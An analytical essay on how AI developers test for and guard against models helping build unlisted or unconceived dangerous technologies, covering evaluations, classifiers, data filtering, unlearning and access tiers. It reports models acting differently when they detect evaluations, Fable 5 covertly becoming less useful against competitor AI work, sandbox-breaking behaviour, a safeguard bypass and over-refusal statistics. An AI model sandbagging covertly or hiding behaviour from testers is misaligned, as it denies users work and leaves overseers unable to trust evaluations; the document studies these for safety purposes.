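Hähnel's example of a downstream technology is a specialised AI system, so AI development is the domain closest to his argument. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The blogger thezvi, who reports this estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that it concerns an internal model more advanced than the released Mythos 5.2. He thinks the estimate undermines Anthropic's decision not to treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached the company's threshold for this kind of risk.

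OpenAI has made the opposite decision about GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement.

These findings concern expert staff at companies with enormous computing resources, so they are poor evidence about someone who builds a malicious program at home. They also measure only how fast the work goes, so they can't show which AI systems people will build or what harm those systems might do.

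### New discoveries and new hazards

Most studies so far are about known technologies. The more worrying part of Hähnel's argument is about new ones, so it matters whether models can contribute to something nobody has done before.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five different targets. Protein design previously required specialised programs and considerable expertise in running them. General models may therefore replace the molecule program from the opening example for some purposes. The results call for some caution because OpenAI was describing its own product, specialised models still supplied some of the sequences and helped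 choose which candidates to test, and the general models remained clearly weaker at predicting a complete protein structure.

Specialised models have gone further in biology. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This is evidence about the specialised tool in the middle of the chain, not about language models.

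Other claims are harder to assess. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company's models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic also credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen disputes how much credit Claude deserves. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times.

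If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude contributed less than Anthropic suggested. That matters less for indirect risk than for the question of whether a model can invent something by itself, because a dangerous technology is just as dangerous when people and a model develop it together. But it would mean that an attacker has to supply some of the ideas.

In biology, the available evidence suggests that models are better at carrying out someone else's idea than at coming up with a dangerous one. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra, and they judged it weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). But a model from the same family can design a protein once a researcher has told it what the protein should do.

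In software, by contrast, the models in the Zero Energy test devised new techniques themselves. One likely reason is that a model attacking a network can test an approach within minutes and try another if it fails, whereas testing a proposed pathogen requires slow and expensive laboratory work. If this is right, unforeseen dangerous programs are likely to appear before unforeseen dangerous organisms or materials. That would make containment harder, since controls on physical materials do little against programs.

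### What developers choose to test

The evidence covers these domains and few others largely because developers test for the dangers listed in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that most cover two to four types of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over AI systems, which includes automated AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's framework focuses on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that its models act against human intentions, and the company also reports separate cyber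 tests.

Most companies don't explain why they leave other risks out. Cohere is an exception. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that replicate themselves, because it considers the studies methodologically immature. Its wording is close to that of Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere. Weak studies are a reason to doubt a claimed danger, but a company that stops testing for the danger because of them won't produce better studies.

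OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for adding a risk to their frameworks. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Most of these criteria are sensible for setting priorities, but requiring a risk to be measurable excludes technologies nobody has conceived of yet, however dangerous they may be.

Goldstein and Sastry's framework has the same limitation. An assessor has to specify the danger, Y, before starting, and none of the three stages identifies a new one. That is reasonable for a method of judging whether people exaggerate a particular danger, but a developer could apply it perfectly to every danger on its list and learn nothing about any others.

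Developers have partly addressed this by setting separate thresholds for known and novel threats. Anthropic's are CB-1 and CB-2, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's corresponding levels are High and Critical. The table gives OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and its Critical cyber threshold as OpenAI described it before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

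| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do | Latest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon | Mythos 5.1 reaches it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 do not reach it |
| OpenAI High (biological and chemical) | Meaningfully help novices create known threats | GPT-6.2 Astra reaches it |
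| OpenAI Critical (biological and chemical) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | GPT-6.2 Astra does not reach it |
| OpenAI Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | GPT-6.2 Astra reaches it |

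The thresholds for novel threats improve on a list because they can apply to weapons that do not exist yet. They would cover the new molecules from the MegaSyn experiment, for example. But they apply only to chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a model helped someone develop a harmful technology of another kind, CB-2 would not cover it, however novel it was.

The boundary between known and novel also depends on judgement. Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes. If the threshold changes, ratings made at different times are hard to compare.

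### How developers test for a novel threat

A developer can't write test questions about an unknown weapon and can't responsibly ask people to invent one, so Anthropic gives teams of experts demanding substitute tasks. For Mythos 5.2, one task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. The participants had 16 hours with the model, and graders then scored their reports.

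Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, which suggests that the model saves a lot of time. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. thezvi, who quotes these results, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed the threshold.

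The results depend heavily on participants' guesses about what they could have done without the model and graders' guesses about how long the work would take. A comparison group working without the model, like the one in Hong and colleagues' trial, would be more convincing, though leading experts are scarce and expensive. It is also unclear how well a harmless task stands in for designing a weapon, since a weapon designer has to meet different requirements and may have nobody to ask for help.

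OpenAI tests parts of the same ability separately. Turner describes Bio-Probe, an evaluation in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot simply remember the answers. Another evaluation, EUREKA-Bench, requires the model to develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. Graders assess the method's novelty separately from its accuracy, so a strange but useless idea does not count as a success. An outside company also tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone.

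These evaluations are exploratory, and OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for what would be concerning in the laboratory simulation. EUREKA-Bench is still especially relevant to indirect risk because it lets a developer measure the general ability behind a danger without naming the danger. Its tasks ask a model to build specialised tools, and OpenAI's stated reason for it is that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate.

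### Looking for dangers that are not on the list

In HKU Bulletin's *The Threat of Harm* (2023), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who co-wrote *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, argued that a short list of tests is a problem because having no test for a capability is not evidence that a model lacks it. Researchers can examine a model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, or by interacting with it. There was no benchmark for making smallpox, and people interacting with a model would have to try every capability one at a time.

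The lack of a test isn't evidence that a model can or can't do something, and this includes helping to build technologies nobody has conceived of yet. Anyone estimating the risk has to rely on what else is known about the model, such as its general ability in science. Even when a model fails a test, that is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

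To look beyond this evidence, developers can use general scientific ability as a warning sign. *LABBench2* (2026) is a benchmark that measures research skills in biology rather than particular dangers. Models scored between 26% and 46% lower on it than on the version it replaces, partly because they had to write their own answers and work with realistic files. A developer could infer from a sharp rise in such scores that models can help with more kinds of research, including kinds nobody has tested.

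But a general score is little help in identifying where the danger lies. Gupta and colleagues found different uplift in each of their four domains and concluded that general benchmarks could not have predicted the differences. Hong and colleagues found only a modest benefit from models that had done very well on biology benchmarks. Developers also want high scores. A high score may justify a closer look at a model, but it can't by itself show whether the model will mainly help with medicine or will also help with weapons.

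Open-ended red teaming is more direct. In red teaming, people try to make a system do harm so that its developer can prevent that harm, and in the open-ended form nobody tells them which harm to look for. OpenAI's exercise with the two pandemic experts was close to open-ended. The experts used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual refusals and kept their prompts short and general, like those of an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. OpenAI held the exercise in a secure environment and published only the overall verdict, because the details could have given someone a dangerous idea.

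The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the verdict. Two people can explore only a small part of what a model might suggest, and experts in pandemics will mostly find pandemic risks. Even experts may fail to recognise a dangerous idea, as happened with mirror life. A group with more varied expertise would find more dangerous ideas, but the risk of leaks would be greater.

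Another approach is to fix the goal and leave the method open, as AISI did in its cyber test. The institute could observe whether the models got into the network without having to foresee how, so it found techniques that nobody had listed. Researchers could use the same approach wherever they can state a harmful outcome and simulate it safely. They can't do this for most physical technologies, and the approach will never reveal a type of harm that nobody thought to set as a goal.

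In horizon scanning, experts regularly search research papers, patents and other sources for early signs of technologies that might become important, and discuss which ones deserve attention. This can get unlisted technologies listed, and could have picked up mirror life well before 2024. It is much less useful for a technology that a model and its user develop in private, because there are few early signs to find.

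Developers have promised very little work to identify unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to searching for them. Overall scores were also low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34% for Anthropic, but at least some companies did much better on other criteria.

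The low scores partly reflect the method. The researchers assessed only what companies had promised in their frameworks, so a company that searches for unknown risks without promising to would get no credit. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had continued. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped G42 write its framework.

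OpenAI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that practice now goes beyond those written promises. But a company can drop a pilot with two experts before its next release without breaking any commitment. The EU's Code of Practice sets some requirements for the content of frameworks, but companies still largely decide how hard to look for dangers they have not named.

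## Can safeguards in the model stop help with a danger nobody has listed?

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its conversations with a second program, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Each safeguard has to separate dangerous material from harmless material. For a listed technology such as VX, the developer can decide in advance what counts as dangerous. For an unlisted one, the model would have to work out for itself that something is wrong, or a rule written for another danger would have to happen to cover it.

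### Can a model recognise an unlisted danger?

The biologist Kevin Esvelt had a rare chance to test this in late 2024. He had co-authored the technical report on mirror bacteria, which was not yet published, so no model could have learned its conclusions from training data. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) describes the study.

Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. All twelve could search the web, and ten could also use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Language models then scored the answers out of 100 by how well they matched the report. Those with Sonnet averaged 28.5 and the other two averaged 43.5, though with so few people the difference means little. A magazine article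 from 2010 scored 36.

Esvelt himself also questioned Sonnet, trying not to give away what he knew. Sonnet's summary of the conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 and kept answering that mirror bacteria could not survive in any environment, even when he repeatedly asked it to explain.

Sonnet had often given the participants a similar wrong answer, that mirror bacteria would find nothing they could eat, and most of them seem to have accepted it. Esvelt asked Sonnet to give examples and reconsider its answers whether or not they were right, and he knew which side issues to ignore. Sonnet apparently had most of the knowledge it needed, but a user had to doubt its first answer to get a good one.

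From these results Esvelt proposes four stages of capability:

1. The model cannot explain the danger even to an expert who already knows about it.
2. It can explain the danger to that expert, but not to an expert who is unaware of it.
3. It can explain the danger to an expert who is unaware of it.
4. It can explain the danger to someone with no relevant skills.

Esvelt puts Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. A model at the second stage is a poor safeguard. It would reassure a well-meaning biologist who doesn't know a project is dangerous, and it would confirm the suspicions of an expert who is looking for a weapon. A more capable model could warn the biologist, but it could also give a malicious user an idea they would never have had. That user might even infer from a refusal that the project is worth a closer look. He tested only whether the models could explain the danger,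 so his results don't show whether they would have refused to help.

The study is very small and covers one threat. Only Esvelt gave the expert guidance, and he acknowledges that he may have leaked hints unintentionally. Sonnet also helped grade the answers. Nobody can simply repeat the test on newer models, because the report is public and has probably entered their training data. The two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI judged it weak at creating novel threats, but a model may be better at recognising a danger in someone else's project than at inventing one.

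A new test would need a danger that experts have identified and kept secret. Esvelt suggests that developers invite biologists with private concerns to question new models in a secure setting. Biologists could also train a "spotter" model to look for one secret threat in large numbers of conversations with the new model. Both methods could help with unlisted technologies but not with unconceived ones, because a biologist has to think of the threat first.

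A model might also use cruder clues. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Novel Threats? Part 1*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an independent researcher proposes six ways a model might recognise an unlisted danger such as mirror life.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Could it catch an unlisted danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary triggering | Particular words lead to a refusal | Only if the request happens to contain those words |
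| Category matching | The request resembles a known category, such as biological weapons | Yes, if the new danger resembles an old one |
| Principled inference | The model reasons that its help could cause harm, however the user frames the request | Yes, if the model can work out the harm |
| Actionability gradients | The model shares general knowledge but refuses practical instructions | Yes, but most practical instructions are harmless |
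| User sophistication | The model judges the user's skill from the wording and is more careful with skilled users | Yes, but it would mostly obstruct honest experts |
| Model inference | The model sees that an innocent-looking question is a step towards something harmful | Yes, if the model knows where the steps lead |

The post reports no results, so the last column is based only on reasoning. The researcher plans to ask several models how they think about safety. Their answers would be weak evidence, because a model's explanation of a refusal may not match what caused the refusal. Comparing the models' responses to pairs of requests that differ in one respect would be more informative.

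The post also raises the possibility that a model too weak to predict the danger a question could lead to is too weak to give useful help. This is only partly reassuring, because early in 2024 a model could have correctly answered a question about mirror-image enzymes without being able to predict what a whole mirror bacterium might do.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers adjust a model's parameters using examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. The model learns a pattern from these examples, so it can also refuse requests it has never seen. Whether it will refuse to help with an unlisted technology depends on which pattern it has learned.

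In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how refusal training carries over to new questions, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained small models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. Some of the models had learned from text with medical content filtered out. When the researchers had removed individual medical words and phrases, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. When they had removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

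Rathi and Radford think the more successful model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This suggests a threat-agnostic safeguard in which a model refuses anything unfamiliar, but such a model would refuse much new science and still help with a dangerous technology made from familiar parts. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects they had never learned, so a developer could hardly rely on unfamiliarity to separate dangerous from harmless work within a single field.

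Indirect risk would remain even if models became better at recognising weapons. A model that recognised VX in any form would still have no reason to refuse the chemist in the opening example. To prevent the later misuse, the developer would need a rule against the medicine program itself, and that rule would also block drug research.

### Classifiers

Developers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check users' requests, a model's answers, or both, and to block whatever breaks their rules. Anthropic introduced a system of this kind in 2025, called constitutional classifiers. Its developers write rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. A language model uses the rules to generate many examples, and engineers train the classifiers on those examples. Other classifiers examine the main model's internal activity instead of its words.

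A classifier can catch requests that its rules do not mention individually. For example, a rule about nerve agents would probably catch a request to make one of the new VX-like molecules from the MegaSyn experiment. But classifiers, like refusals, work best on requests that resemble their training examples, and a technology nobody has thought of yet may not resemble any of them. In early 2024, a rule about biological weapons would probably have missed a question about mirror-image enzymes.

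The main advantage of classifiers is that developers can update them without retraining the large model. To add a danger, a developer writes a rule, generates examples, retrains the classifier and checks how many ordinary requests it now blocks. A developer could have started on this the same day as the mirror-life warning, whereas the US government took 19 months to restrict even its own funding. The developer could also run the new classifier on any conversations it had kept, to check whether anyone had already received help. But it could not undo that help, and the new rule would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

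This makes classifiers well suited to unlisted technologies that an expert has identified and is willing to report. Most of the remaining delay is the time the expert takes to become convinced of the danger and tell the developer.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and determined users sometimes still reach it. Developers can instead filter the training data by removing text on a dangerous subject before the model learns from it.

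In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They started with 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as relevant to biological threats, and had a language model pick out key terms. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to recheck flagged documents from the final stage of training, which reduced the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

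The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they judged each possible answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant text, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them.

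The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need from a model, and the models were much weaker than leading commercial ones. The filtered models could also use dangerous information from outside sources, such as a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool may gain little from the model. That seems right for simple facts, but less so when the model can explain a difficult paper or apply it to a new problem.

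Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. They removed tokens about medicine while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Models with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

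Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. Their classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time, and filtering became substantially less effective when they deliberately added more errors.

In both experiments, someone had to identify the subject first. O'Brien and colleagues took their terms from documents that others had flagged, and Rathi and Radford chose a field with an established name and plenty of examples. A developer who built a filter from known biological threats in 2023 would have had little reason to remove papers on mirror-image enzymes. No document describes a technology that nobody has conceived. A model could help build it only by combining documents about other things, so the developer would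 have to remove those documents.

One approach is to remove a whole field of knowledge from the model. A model that knew almost no biology would be little help with any biological weapon, including one nobody has thought of. Rathi and Radford's results with medicine suggest this is possible, at least in small models. But the model would be just as little help to biologists, and it could still contribute to dangers from other fields.

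### Removing knowledge after training

Developers filter training data before a model learns from it, so filtering cannot remove knowledge that someone recognizes as dangerous only after training. Developers can then try unlearning, which means altering the trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. In RMU, a leading method, they train the model to produce scrambled internal activity for text on the unwanted subject while preserving its activity for other text. They can do this as soon as they learn of a danger, but the knowledge tends to return with further training. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU.

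In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model so that one subject could be removed later. They reserved part of the model for that subject and let documents labelled with it change only that part. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. They tested the method by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology, the model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained on filtered data did. Restoring the biology took about seven times as much text as it did after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

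The method also works when labels are incomplete. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on simple stories in English and Spanish, left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, and then used the method to remove the model's Spanish. It removed more Spanish than filtering did, though the model's English got somewhat worse. The unlabelled Spanish stories had mostly changed the reserved part, presumably because that part already handled Spanish.

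Reserving part of a model for a chosen subject could help with some unlisted technologies. If a developer reserved it for the whole of biology, text relevant to mirror bacteria would probably end up there even without its own label. If the developer reserved it only for known biological weapons, the same text might look more like ordinary chemistry and stay in the rest of the model. The developer has to choose the subject before training. Developers can apply unlearning later, once someone identifies the danger, but it is much easier to undo.

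### Can a model work out what is missing?

Even when a developer knows what to remove, a capable model might reconstruct it from what remains. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave Paris a meaningless code name and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of its distance and direction from other places, none of which identified the city. Afterwards, the model could often say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the statements again or writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks used to compare them. But performance was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn something complicated.

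In a related 2025 study, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, researchers taught models facts about fictitious chatbots. GPT-4o could use these facts to infer which chatbot had produced a set of example responses, but only for some of the behaviours tested. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed altogether.

A dangerous technology is much harder to infer than the identity of a city. The hints about Paris were plentiful and all concerned one simple fact, whereas hints about a weapon might be few and scattered among unrelated documents. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models can infer a fact from hints, but weak evidence that a filtered model could reconstruct a weapon. But the larger model did better in both studies, and current models are far more capable than the models tested.

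Current models can also reason at length before they answer, which gives them another way to fill gaps in their knowledge but gives developers something to monitor. Rathi and Radford expect that a filtered model would have to write out a lot of reasoning about a subject it had not learned, and that a classifier could read this reasoning and block the answer. This would help with a listed danger, but with an unlisted one the classifier might check every step and find nothing that breaks its rules.

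### The cost of broader rules

Broader rules could catch more unlisted dangers, but they also block more ordinary science. Suppose users send a model a million scientific requests, and answering 100 of them would help someone build an unlisted dangerous technology. A narrow filter might stop 10 of the 100 and wrongly block 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. A broad filter might stop 80 and wrongly block 5%, or about 50,000. The broad filter would block about 700 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stopped. These figures are invented, but dangerous requests are presumably rare, so even a small error rate affects many honest users.

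Filters can be imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Developers may tolerate this in training data, because a model can often learn the same biology from another document. But a scientist who receives a refusal loses help with the work at hand. Even in training data, strict filtering can do harm. When Rathi and Radford tried stricter token filters, the models became worse at everything, including subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

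It is hard to say how often models wrongly refuse scientific requests. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested four models on 512 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 refused 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 10%, and a Mistral model answered them all. Many of these refusals may have been right. Controlled substances, including pharmaceuticals, made up 86% of the topics, and some prompts asked about making illegal drugs more potent. Only 9% of the topics were chemicals useful for recycling plastic, where a refusal is more likely to be a mistake.

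All four models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. They do suggest that developers set very different thresholds for refusing the same questions. Noever and McKee also describe a much larger collection of over 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, but none of its ten categories is about dual-use science. A more useful study would collect requests from working scientists and have experts decide in advance which ones a model should answer. It could then report mistaken refusals separately from justified ones.

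Broad refusals may also make it harder to identify new dangers. The scientists who warned about mirror life had to work out how mirror bacteria might feed, spread and cause infections. A model that refused every question on the subject could not help with that analysis or with work on mirror-image medicines.

A rule about outcomes may interfere less with legitimate research than a rule about topics. A rule against helping to create new self-replicating organisms, for example, would cover mirror bacteria but leave most drug research alone. But it would work only when the model can predict what a project will lead to, and with the chemist's program even the user doesn't know. Rathi and Radford suggest reducing the interference in another way, by giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one.

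## What does limiting access to the model achieve?

Limiting who may use a language model seems to skip the first of the five containment tasks, naming the danger. People without access can't build anything with the model, including things nobody has conceived of yet. Unlike a rule about what the model may answer, an access rule therefore doesn't require anyone to describe the danger.

The argument holds fully only if nobody uses the model. A developer who gives some people access has to decide who gets it and for what kinds of work. Those decisions can again depend on a list of named dangers.

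### Staged release and hosted access

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, so that risks can emerge at one stage before the next begins. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, cautions that research on a model's effects on society can take weeks, months or sometimes years. Developers usually combine staged release with hosted access, in which the model stays on a provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can then add a filter, close an account or switch the model off.

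In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* says they reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small group, mainly security specialists and infrastructure providers.

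Fable 5 became unavailable after someone found a way around its safeguards and the US government responded with export controls. By 1 July, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both back, and Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A provider could likewise withdraw a hosted model after learning of an unforeseen danger. Withdrawal would stop the model from giving further help, but it would not undo anything people had already built.

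Releasing a model in stages is less useful for discovering such a danger. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would find a dangerous new use for a model. A trial with 5,000 users has only about a 5% chance of including such a user. The Glasswing organisations' job was to find flaws in software, so they were unlikely to notice a danger in chemistry. The two months between the preview and Fable 5's public release were also too short for a danger like mirror life to become apparent.

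### How developers place users in tiers

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for later versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two ways to get access to Mythos, the Cyber Verification Program for security work and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. OpenAI announced the access tiers for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. It gave Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of alpha testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

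| Access in September 2026 | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Most work, including finding software flaws. Requests to exploit those flaws or to do life-science research go to less capable Opus models |
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations | Advanced work in cybersecurity or the life sciences |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Scans of a customer's code by Mythos 5.1, without direct access to the model |
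| Astra, ordinary account | General users | Most work, with limits on advanced cybersecurity |
| Astra, higher-risk account | Users OpenAI considers a higher risk | The same, but the model refuses more cyber requests |
| Astra, alpha tester | The US government and selected protectors of critical infrastructure | Full cyber capabilities |

Almost every distinction in the table concerns cybersecurity or biology, so the restrictions again depend on a list of named dangers. A user who wanted to develop a dangerous new material or surveillance system would have the full abilities of Fable 5.1, which match those of Mythos 5.1 outside the restricted domains. Fable 5 also had a restriction on AI development. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that the model covertly became less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI system. This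 restriction did limit a downstream technology, but one that Anthropic had named, and the motives were presumably commercial as well as safety-related.

Restricting a whole domain has an advantage over a rule that covers only known biological weapons, because the domain is much broader. Fable's safeguards cover most research in biology, so they would probably have caught a question about mirror-image enzymes in early 2024, had the model existed then.

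But the user would still have received an answer from an Opus model, so restricting the stronger model removes only the extra help it gives. That advantage may not last. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a protein-design test in which Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later that month, scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. The scores show why a developer that restricts one model also has to consider its other models, and Anthropic does apply safeguards to Opus 5.5.

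Developers also have good reasons to narrow their restrictions. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes people who never ask about biology or security, so a biologist would have been blocked much more often. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. That may be true for the dangers it tested, but nobody can measure how many unlisted dangers the older, cruder safeguards would have blocked by accident.

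### Vetting and the honest user

A verified-user programme is meant to separate people with legitimate work from attackers. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI expanded its programme earlier in 2026 to thousands of individual security specialists and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers that require stronger authentication. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits members from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests.

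Checking identity outside the conversation makes sense because a model has little evidence about who is talking to it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. A formal application is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt, and the developer can close the account of a verified user who breaks the rules.

Vetting does much less to reduce indirect risk, because the chemist in the opening example has a legitimate project and would probably qualify for access. If anything, vetting gives the most capable models to the people most likely to produce powerful specialised tools. Someone else can then steal or copy a tool without applying to Anthropic or OpenAI.

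A developer could put conditions on what verified users make with the model. For example, a laboratory that used it to write a molecule program might have to store the program securely and report any theft. Such conditions would help with many unforeseen tools because the laboratory would not have to know how a thief might misuse them. But they would burden ordinary research, and the developer would struggle to check compliance once the finished program no longer needed the language model.

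Access tiers based on a model's general ability would not require a list of dangerous domains. A developer could require proof of identity for its most capable model, whatever the subject, and restrict new users to a weaker one. This could slow down someone who wanted to build a weapon that no expert had thought of. But it would also apply to students, novelists and small companies, nearly all of whom are harmless, and people without identity documents or a recognised employer would have the most difficulty getting access. Developers have so far preferred to restrict only a few domains.

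### Restriction on unresolved doubt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI then ran more evaluations, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

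Frontier safety frameworks usually impose restrictions after tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI restricted Astra before it knew whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold, and it turned out that the model had. If OpenAI had waited for proof, staff would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

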